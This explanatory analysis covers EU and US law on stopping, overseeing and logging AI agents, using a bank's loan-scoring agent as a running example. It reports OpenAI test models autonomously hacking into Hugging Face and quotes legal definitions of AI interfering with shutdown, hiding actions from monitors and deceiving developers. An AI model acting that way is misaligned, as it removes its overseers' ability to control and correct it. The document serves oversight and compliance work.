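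If the software company decides that the bank's agent performs only a narrow procedural task and is therefore not high-risk, it will still have to write down its reasons and register the agent. Cooley reports that the Commission had proposed dropping this registration but that the EU's legislators kept it in a simpler form.

Public authorities that deploy high-risk systems must register their use, and the entry includes a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. A bank's assessment goes only to its supervisor.

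### Six months, three years or ten

The retention periods are poorly matched. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* lists what a provider must keep for ten years, including the technical documentation and the declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Logs may be deleted after six months if that suits the system's purpose. An investigator examining a system eight years later could therefore have documentation of how the provider built it but no record of what the system did.

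Six months is short for a refused loan, because an applicant may learn only a year later that a neighbour with the same income got a mortgage. Banks must keep their logs with their financial-services records, and Article 19, as reproduced at activeMind.legal, sets the same rule for financial institutions that are providers. Other deployers would do well to keep logs for at least as long as people can complain or sue, after removing any personal data not needed to explain a decision.

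When the bank opens an investigation, someone also has to suspend automatic deletion of the records concerned, or evidence may be lost before the investigation ends.

### Why the records belong on the administrative side

An honest assessment describes the system's weak points, which could help someone exploit them. A fraudster who learned that staff check 20 changes an hour could work out how many false payslips to send. The activity log is also sensitive because it holds the incomes and employers of thousands of people. Neither record should be on a screen that 200 loan officers can open, and especially not in a folder that the agent can search. The bank could still publish a summary of the assessment, and Canada already publishes results. Article 26 requires the bank to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them in any case.

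The register and the assessment also need the same protection against editing as the other logs, including from the people they describe. If the operator who stopped the agent too late can edit the register, they may change the recorded delay from seven minutes to two.

The strongest reason to keep impact assessments in the administrative interface is probably that it can link them to the version in use. An assessment of version 5.0 may be wrong for version 5.1. Because staff install new versions through the interface, it can block 5.1 until someone either updates the assessment or records why no update is necessary. A shared folder can't do this. For urgent repairs, the bank could allow installation first and require the paperwork within five days, so that the rule doesn't keep a known fault in service.

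The record should identify the model, the prompt, the settings and the agent's permissions together, because a version number alone is not specific enough. The new prompt in the example broke the agent without any change to the model, and a software company may update a hosted model without renaming it.

### A chain of three log entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so that a later change to one entry no longer matches the next. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which nobody can work out by hand. A toy version with three digits shows the principle:

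fingerprint = last three digits of (7 × previous fingerprint + time + staff number + action code)

The codes are 1 for a stop, 2 for cancelling a credential and 3 for approving a new version. The chain starts from 000.

| Entry | Time | Staff number | Action | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02 | 31 | Stop the agent (1) | 000 | 0 + 1402 + 31 + 1 = 1434 | 434 |
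| 2 | 14:09 | 12 | Cancel its credential (2) | 434 | 3038 + 1409 + 12 + 2 = 4461 | 461 |
| 3 | 15:40 | 27 | Approve version 5.1 (3) | 461 | 3227 + 1540 + 27 + 3 = 4797 | 797 |

If the operator later changes the first recorded time to 13:57 to look quicker, the first fingerprint becomes 389. The second entry still contains 434, so any program that checks the entries will detect the mismatch.

A more careful forger would also recalculate the fingerprints, changing the second to 146 and the third to 592, so that the forged chain was consistent. The bank can detect this only if someone outside the forger's reach has a copy of the original final fingerprint, 797. The bank could send the latest fingerprint to its auditors every night. Without that copy, a forger could also delete entry 3 undetected, because the remaining two entries would still form a valid chain.

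Even without this, it is easy to find a second entry with the same fingerprint under the toy function. For example, a stop at 14:03 by employee 30 also gives 434. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an entry with SHA-256.

A sound chain with outside copies proves that the entries have not changed since someone copied the fingerprint, but not that they were true in the first place. Entry 1 records a command, but the agent may have carried on for another minute. Someone pressed the button from Employee 31's account, but it may have been a colleague. If the server's clock was wrong, the chain preserves the wrong time. A change made through a route without logging never enters the chain. The bank needs other evidence to check these things, such as the database's own log or a camera at the server room.

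A chain also makes lawful deletion awkward, since removing an old entry breaks the link to the next. The usual remedy is to keep names and incomes in a separate store and put only a reference number in the chain. Staff can then delete the personal data when its retention period ends without breaking the chain.

### Are completed assessments any good?

Nobody can yet judge assessments under Article 27 from experience, because none is compulsory before December 2027. Evidence on similar duties is discouraging, though much of it concerns whether organisations do the work at all. In a 2024 survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit, central government organisations reported 433 AI systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of those in use. In New York City, employers that use automated hiring tools must publish a yearly bias audit. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024),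 checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. A missing audit is not necessarily a breach, because the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them.

A completed impact assessment can still be inadequate, and one that assumes its conclusion will rarely find a reason to stop a deployment. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found South Wales Police's data protection assessment for live facial recognition deficient because the police had wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe people's right to privacy.

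Supporters of assessments tend to blame problems on the method and the lack of help. CECU (2025), a Spanish consumer federation, compares several approaches. It praises the Dutch government's method for bringing different professions together and encouraging reflection, but finds that it needs a facilitator to keep the assessment from being superficial. The Council of Europe's method includes an option to stop the project, which Article 27 lacks. FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights, wants clear and consistent guidance. Several templates are already available. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out the key elements of one, and ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes deployers through five phases.

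Better forms will help somewhat, but assessments will probably improve more if someone with power over the deployer reads them. In October 2023 the UK's data protection regulator told Snap that it might have to stop offering its chatbot My AI in Britain, because the company seemed not to have adequately assessed the risks to users, including children. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024. One case proves little, and Snap had far more lawyers than most deployers. Still, if supervisors only file the assessments that banks send them under Article 27, those assessments are likely to resemble the weaker ones.

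Before launch, the bank could run its own test of the finished assessment by giving it to an operator who had no part in writing it, describing a fault, and asking which control to use and whom to call. If the operator can't find the answers in a few minutes, the entries for (e) and (f) need rewriting.

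## What does European Union law require of these controls?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who can use it. Neither article applies to the bank before December 2027. The EU's cybersecurity rules already apply, and they are much more specific about separating administration from ordinary work.

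### Article 14: overriding and stopping the system

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's Article 14 page, a provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The bank's software company could therefore program a button that suspends scoring, or it could provide no button and write in the manual that the bank should be ready to close its own gateway.

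The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. They must also enable the people who oversee the system to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| What Article 14(4) requires | Example at the bank | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | An operator sees that the agent is changing twice as many records as usual | Administrative |
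| (b) Stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily | A loan officer checks the payslips even when the score looks plausible | User |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A loan officer can see which data lowered a score | User |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A loan officer grants a mortgage despite a low score | User |
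| (e) Intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure | An operator halts the agent | Administrative |

Article 14 lists these abilities together, as if one group had all of them. At the bank, loan officers can override a score, which changes the outcome for one applicant, while operators use a separate interface to stop the agent, which affects everyone with an open application. A provider that put both functions on the loan officers' screen would probably still comply with the article, but 200 more accounts could then halt lending.

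The stop has to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A button that stopped the agent between two related changes, leaving a new employer recorded alongside an old income, would arguably not meet this requirement.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For example, if a stadium's cameras flagged a visitor as a banned fan, one guard could not confirm the match alone and turn the visitor away. EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate, so it may not apply where a mistake would be most serious. The rule does not apply to the bank, even if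 it compares new customers' faces with their passport photos, because confirming that a person is who they claim to be does not count as remote identification.

### Article 15: protecting the system against attack

Article 15 requires providers to make high-risk systems accurate, robust and secure. The system must withstand outsiders who try to change its behaviour or results, for example by tampering with training data or writing inputs that mislead the model. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to handle faults inside the system. If a stranger could alter credit scores through a provider's administrative login, the provider would struggle to show that it complied.

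The article's security rules concern unauthorised third parties, and an AI agent that gains access to its own controls is not obviously one. A regulator could treat such an agent as a fault that the system should have withstood, but the article leaves this unclear.

Some high-risk systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. If such a system meets that law's essential requirements, and the provider's declaration of conformity covers them, authorities treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and in July 2026 the EU repeated it in the AI Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to make it more visible. The provider must still show that the system is accurate and robust.

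### Articles 20 and 26: what happens when something goes wrong

A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the AI Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. Under the Act's definitions, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching further customers, while a recall can include switching off systems that customers already have. If the system also presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

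Article 20 requires the provider to tell deployers what it has done, but not to warn them first. A software company that hosts the scoring model could therefore lawfully disable it for every bank during working hours without notice. If the model runs on the bank's own servers, the company may be unable to disable it without the bank's help. The contract should cover both cases.

Even before anything goes wrong, Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Banks are most likely to neglect authority. An operator who has to telephone a director before pausing the agent arguably doesn't have it. The July amendments relaxed the Act's general duty to train staff in AI, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the more specific duty in Article 26 remains.

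The bank must suspend the system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind described in Article 20. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In practice, an operator should stop the system before notifying anyone.

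The duty to suspend covers risks that arise when a deployer uses the system as instructed. If the bank caused a fault with its own unauthorised prompt, it has instead breached the duty to follow instructions. A special rule lets banks meet their monitoring duty by following financial governance rules. The rule mentions only monitoring, so it is safer to assume that the duty to suspend still applies, although a bank might argue that the rule covers both duties because they are in the same subparagraph on the European Commission's Article 26 page.

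A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 20. From December 2027, the original provider of a system like the bank's must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. This does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. From the same date, the Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts. The bank's software company could use this agreement to secure a way to cut off the model behind the agent.

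### The Commission's powers since August 2026

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, have their own rules. Their developers have had duties since August 2025, and the EU AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Cooley explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request three kinds of measures from a developer:

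- steps to comply with its duties
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with such a request. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the developer offers. If the Commission had a model withdrawn, the bank's agent could lose it as abruptly as users lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

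The AI Office also supervises some complete AI systems, mainly those that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. Companies that resist an inspection or ignore a decision risk daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The bank remains under its national financial supervisor, even if its agent comes from a company that the AI Office supervises.

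These powers are too slow to work as an emergency stop, for example when an agent is deleting records. They are better suited to a dispute over a product's design. Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

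### The new dates

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed most duties for high-risk systems. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have started. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as software for recruitment or loan scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities that will supervise the rules. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it found that standards and other tools were ready, or on a set final date at the latest. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

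Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers "operators", which the Act defines broadly, so it frees the bank from Article 26 as well as the software company from Article 14. It ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but has no end date for a private bank.

It also covers copies of the same version that customers install later. According to the recitals, the explanatory part of the amending regulation, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market. If the software company sells version 5.0 of the scoring model to another bank in November 2027, the bank in the example could install that version in January 2028, or even in 2029, without the Act requiring a stop control. If the first sale anywhere in the EU takes place on 3 December 2027, every copy needs a stop control.

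### Standards and guidelines: mostly drafts

If a harmonised standard is ready in time, providers can use it to interpret Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard reflects the law and, if it does, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

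CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard written for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard has had this legal effect since 14 October 2026. It covers how a provider organises its work, so it is little help to an engineer designing a stop control.

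The standards that would help are still drafts. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. Logging and human oversight now have separate drafts. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. DIN, the German standards body, published the human oversight draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its page for the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

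The oversight draft is more detailed than Article 14. The contents list published by DIN includes clauses on the time available for a reaction, on cases where people cannot intervene in real time, and on overloaded overseers. It divides oversight into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It also has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on moving to a safe state. The clause on reaction time comes under risk management, which suggests that providers will set a time for each system rather than meet one fixed limit. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may be less useful to deployers.

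CEN and CENELEC also introduced a faster procedure, which their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members support a draft at the comment stage, it can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next edition. If the oversight draft takes this route, it may be published with a flaw that a critic found in its stop requirements in September 2026, and corrected only later.

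The Commission's guidelines are also unfinished. In May it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under these guidelines, human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so the bank cannot avoid the rules by having a loan officer make every final decision. Guidance on the requirements themselves will come later, according to the general part of the draft, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 14, 15 and 26 but sets no date for them.

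AESIA's guide is already available but isn't binding. It says that human intervention in every decision is often impossible or undesirable, and recommends stricter checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight. For the bank's agent, which may change 30 records a minute, this would mean strong automatic limits.

### Where the law requires separate administration

The clearest rules on separation come from two regulations that do not mention the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets security requirements under the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It binds eleven kinds of digital business, including cloud companies, data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Developing AI does not bring a company under the regulation, but hosting AI for customers as a cloud service probably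 does, unless the company is small.

Point 11.3 of the regulation's annex requires that administrative accounts be used only for administration and connect only to administration systems. It also requires strong authentication for administrators, such as a second login factor, and administrative rights that are assigned to individuals and kept as narrow as possible. The company must review these rights at planned intervals and document the result. Under point 11.4, the company must use administration systems only for administration, keep them logically separate from other software, and protect access to them with authentication and encryption. Point 6.8 also requires a dedicated administration network, separate from the one used for ordinary operations.

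To install version 5.1 of the scoring model on a server that the software company hosts, an engineer at the company must switch from the account used for email to an administrative account, log in with a second factor and work from a system used only for administration. If the installation fails, the engineer cannot search the web for the error message on that system. This is inconvenient, and some engineers will look for ways around it.

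The regulation also covers access by programs. Companies must give each system its own identity and grant rights according to least privilege and separation of duties. The law therefore requires these companies to give each AI agent they use its own account, which is also good practice.

Companies must end inactive sessions after a set period, which may delay an emergency stop because an operator who has watched the screen for an hour without touching the console may have to log in again first. The regulation does not specify the length of that period, and a company could choose a longer one for a console that can only stop the system. Shared accounts, such as an emergency account with its password in a sealed envelope, are lawful if the company needs them, explicitly approves them and documents them.

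A business too small to separate conflicting duties may use other measures instead, such as closer supervision by management or more logging. Some requirements apply only where appropriate or feasible, and a company that omits one on those grounds has to document why.

### What a separate network means for a bank

Banks follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774 fills in DORA's details. A single clause in it, Article 13(1)(c), requires a separate administrative network but does not describe it.

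The bank that asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about virtual networks also asked whether a cloud database counted as separate. The EBA answered in *Elaboration on the meaning of a separated and dedicated network* that the cloud, like the other options, "may or may not" be adequate, depending on the firm's own risk assessment.

The question also quoted a strict ban on direct internet access, but that ban is not in the clause as the EBA quotes it. A bank may therefore be able to administer a system in the cloud if it can justify the separation.

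For the bank in the example, a virtual network with a firewall that admits only the key holders' devices would be a defensible minimum. The bank should record why it considers this sufficient, since the supervisor is likely to ask. The agent's machine should not be on this administrative network. If the agent could reach it through a maintenance script, the bank would find it hard to call the network separate.

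### What the law leaves open

Article 14 sets no time limit for a stop. In the earlier calculation, the agent made 680 changes when the bank waited for a credential to expire and 213 when an operator closed the gateway. Both methods halt the agent. Closing the gateway better fits the requirement that measures suit the risk, but no provision rules out waiting for the credential to expire.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to test the stop. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, partly to ensure that they meet requirements such as Article 14, and this arguably includes testing the stop. The Act doesn't require deployers to rehearse the stop afterwards. DORA comes closer for banks because it requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions, which may well include lending. However, it doesn't explicitly require these tests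 to include stopping an AI system.

Three other questions have no direct answer in the AI Act:

- Must the stop work without the AI system's cooperation?
- Must the controls be out of the AI system's reach?
- How many people at the deployer should be able to use the stop at night?

Cybersecurity law partly resolves the question about reach, because it restricts administrative access for programs as well as people. But its purpose is to protect systems from unauthorised use, and a bank could fully isolate its administrative network and still have no emergency stop there.

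### Is Article 14 too vague?

Some scholars doubt that oversight rules of this kind work. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He worries that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. He studied government policy, and much of his evidence concerns people judging individual recommendations, so it is stronger evidence against relying on the loan officer's override than against relying on the operator's stop.

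In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise Article 14's requirement that providers enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not change behaviour, and the causes often lie in the system's design and in working conditions that the deployer controls. A loan officer with five minutes per application will tend to accept the system's score, however good the training was. They want technical standards to draw on research into how people work with AI. The draft oversight standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which may meet part of this criticism.

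Defenders can reply that the flexibility is deliberate because Article 14 covers systems with very different safe states. AESIA's guide gives the examples of a system that decides on public aid and a smart insulin pump. Stopping the aid system for a day would delay some payments, but a pump that simply stopped could endanger the patient. No single time limit or type of button could suit both. The EBA similarly defends the rule on separate networks, arguing that principles that name no technology stay useful as technology changes and let firms choose what fits their risks.

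This is a good argument against a universal limit of, say, ten seconds, but a weaker one against requiring each provider to state how long its stop takes, what state it leaves the system in and when somebody last tested it. The maker of an insulin pump and the supplier of a scoring model would give different answers, and a customer could check both. If the final standard's clause on reaction time requires these statements, it will remove much of the vagueness without changing the law.

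### The bank's duties by date

The table covers the case where version 5.0 first reaches the EU market after 2 December 2027 and the bank starts using it in January 2028.

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The software company, if it hosts the system as a cloud or managed service | Separate administrative accounts, systems and network (Implementing Regulation 2024/2690) |
| 17 January 2025 | The bank | Separate and dedicated administrative network; dedicated administrative accounts where possible (Delegated Regulation 2024/1774) |
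| 2 February 2025, relaxed on 27 July 2026 | The bank and the software company | Measures to support staff's knowledge of AI (AI Act, Article 4) |
| 2 August 2026 | The developer of the general-purpose model behind the agent | Comply with Commission requests, including to restrict or withdraw the model, or face a fine (Articles 93 and 101) |
| 2 December 2027 | The software company, for version 5.0 | Deliver the system with ways to override and stop it, secure it against attack, and correct or disable it if it breaks the rules (Articles 14, 15 and 20) |
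| January 2028, before first use | The bank | Appoint competent people with authority to act, and complete the fundamental rights assessment (Articles 26 and 27) |
| January 2028, during use | The bank | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk and inform the provider and the supervisor (Article 26) |

The bank will probably sign the contract for version 5.0 during 2027, before the duties begin and possibly before the oversight standard is final. It should ask for a stop function with a stated maximum time, a description of the safe state and the right to test both. Those terms would give the bank a working stop even if an earlier sale to another customer exempts version 5.0 from the Act.

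## What do the United States and other countries require or propose?

If the bank's agent runs on an American model, a decision by the federal or California government could shut it down. Most American rules on stopping AI are still proposals, though. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a press release for a House bill, states that nothing currently requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene. The bill's sponsors have an obvious interest in saying so, but the main rules in force support the claim. A White House memorandum requires fail-safes only from federal agencies, and California's law on large developers requires published plans and incident reports.

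Even so, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to the press release, the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Export rules govern who may receive a technology, so they offer no obvious way to order a slowdown or a return to an earlier version.

### In force: fail-safes in federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025 in AGORA's *Memo 25-21*, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. The uses listed as normally high-impact include decisions on federal loans. An agency that scored applicants for a federal housing loan would therefore be in much the same position as the bank, and the rules would still apply if an official made the final decision.

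Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and intervention, and train operators to interpret the AI's output and act on it. They must also give the AI an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The memorandum does not define a fail-safe. For housing loans, it could be a control that halts scoring, or a rule that sends every application to an official when the scores look wrong. An automatic stop also seems to qualify as a fail-safe because, according to a footnote, some safety mechanisms have to act before a human could approve them.

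The fail-safe duty applies only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a way to stop its software could argue that its existing practices don't include one. Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after a written risk assessment, if complying with that requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to the White House budget office.

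Intelligence agencies are exempt, and small pilots must follow the minimum practices only where practicable. The housing agency could test an agent on a few hundred applicants for three months without a stop control if one was impracticable and the agency's AI officer certified the pilot.

### In force: plans and incident reports in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's oversight.

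SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, which has a similar effect if the framework includes a stop. A company that promised to suspend a dangerous model within ten minutes, and then couldn't, might face a penalty of up to $1 million. Developers can avoid this risk by not making such a promise, so the law gives them a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

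Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The largest developers send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California is implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's choices to influence AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

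California's SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to have the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, and a group of experts then wrote a report on what should replace it. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* notes that the experts kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch. SB 53 built on that report.

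Under SB 1047, an emergency stop would have to exist before training begins, so it would also be in place during internal tests, which is when OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face.

### Proposed: the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a company to stop a model.

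The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. If renting one chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million rents 20,000 chips for about 104 days. Because the bill uses the market price, a company that owns its data centres can't stay under the threshold by counting only what it pays for electricity. But if rental prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing power before the bill applied.

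A company has duties if it operates such a system (or a product that incorporates one), offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The bank doesn't meet these conditions because, although it may operate an agent built on a covered model, it doesn't sell access to the model or earn close to $500 million from it. The software company that supplies the bank probably earns too little to qualify. A new developer with an expensive model and no sales last year would also be exempt at first, although the department could change the definitions every year.

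Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to make a rule requiring covered companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the department considers a risk
- shut the technology down

The bill does not define a shutdown, so the department would have to decide what the fourth capability adds to the first. It also does not set a maximum time for a stop, or require drills or a way to stop the model that does not rely on the model itself. The department could presumably add such terms to its rule. It would also have up to 180 days after enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, so these may come three months after the binding rule.

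Throttling is not one of the four capabilities, although the press release describes the bill as requiring developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill puts throttling in a list of graduated measures, along with disabling one capability and moving a dependent service to a backup or an earlier version. The department must consider requiring these measures, but a final rule could leave them all out. The list closely follows the framework by O'Brien and colleagues, and the bill uses their term "deployment corrections."

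### How a federal shutdown order would work

Homeland Security could issue an order once it determined that a covered incident had occurred. It would need to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but could act without their consent. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so the department could suspend a single account or require a complete shutdown.

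The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of its operation), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. CISA would verify this through an audit, an inspection or other forensic work. The duty to preserve evidence is sensible, given that OpenAI lost some of its agents' messages when it rebuilt a service in early July. A bank whose agent ran on the model should receive a notice, but the bill does not require the notice to arrive before the model stops.

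A company would have 48 hours from receiving an order to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would remain in effect in the meantime. The department would have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The text sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, a serious omission for a power that could switch off a product with millions of users.

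The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for violating an order, and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain the four capabilities. At the maximum fine, a company that just met the $500 million threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after violating an order for 25 days. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day, so it could afford the fine for a long time. The Attorney General could also sue, and a court order is probably a greater threat than the fine to the largest developers.

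### Would the July 2026 incident have counted?

The federal bill and SB 53 both depend on their definitions of an incident.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; a catastrophe with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct nobody intended |
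| Behaviour that counts without such harm | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Interfering with a shutdown instruction; hiding capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring; pursuing a goal nobody intended |
| Treatment of tests | For deception, excludes evaluations designed to elicit it | Excludes all structured testing |
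| Deadline for the report | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days |

Nothing suggests that the July break-in injured anyone or caused $1 billion in damage, so deception is the only remaining ground on which SB 53 could cover it. The law's exclusion for tests of deception may not apply, because OpenAI had designed its tests to elicit hacking. But California would have to show that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, calls for advice on widening the definition to cover recently reported loss-of-control incidents. That suggests the governor's office doubts that the present definition covers them.

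The federal bill excludes testing, which makes it harder to apply to the incident because OpenAI was testing the models at the time. However, Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls the break-in an "inadvertent and autonomous hack", which is close to the bill's description of a technology pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The models also gained access they weren't supposed to have.

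The incident probably would not have counted under the bill's current wording, which excludes red-teaming (adversarial testing) and "other structured testing". OpenAI's critics could argue that the attack on Hugging Face wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment and the test ended when the models reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments. OpenAI could also argue that the model that did most of the damage was for internal research, whereas the bill regulates companies that make their technology available to others.

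The press release nevertheless cites the incident as a problem that the bill addresses. The mismatch may be due to timing, since the bill's published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. An amendment could fix the mismatch by excluding only tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

Even then, an order would have come too late, since OpenAI stopped the test runs itself once its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. The duty to report could have helped more. If the monitoring alert of 27 June had counted as an incident, OpenAI's report would have been due by 12 July, and a report on the unauthorised connection in late May would have been due by mid-June. But the deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alert, and the duty would have had little effect if they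 didn't recognise the alert as an incident.

The press release also claims that the bill addresses the problem with Anthropic's models in June. That seems doubtful, because the department could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. An incident need not harm anyone, so the department could act if, for example, a deployed model hid its actions from a monitor. But a dangerous ability, or a known way around a model's safeguards, is not an incident by itself, so the government would probably still have had to rely on its export law in June.

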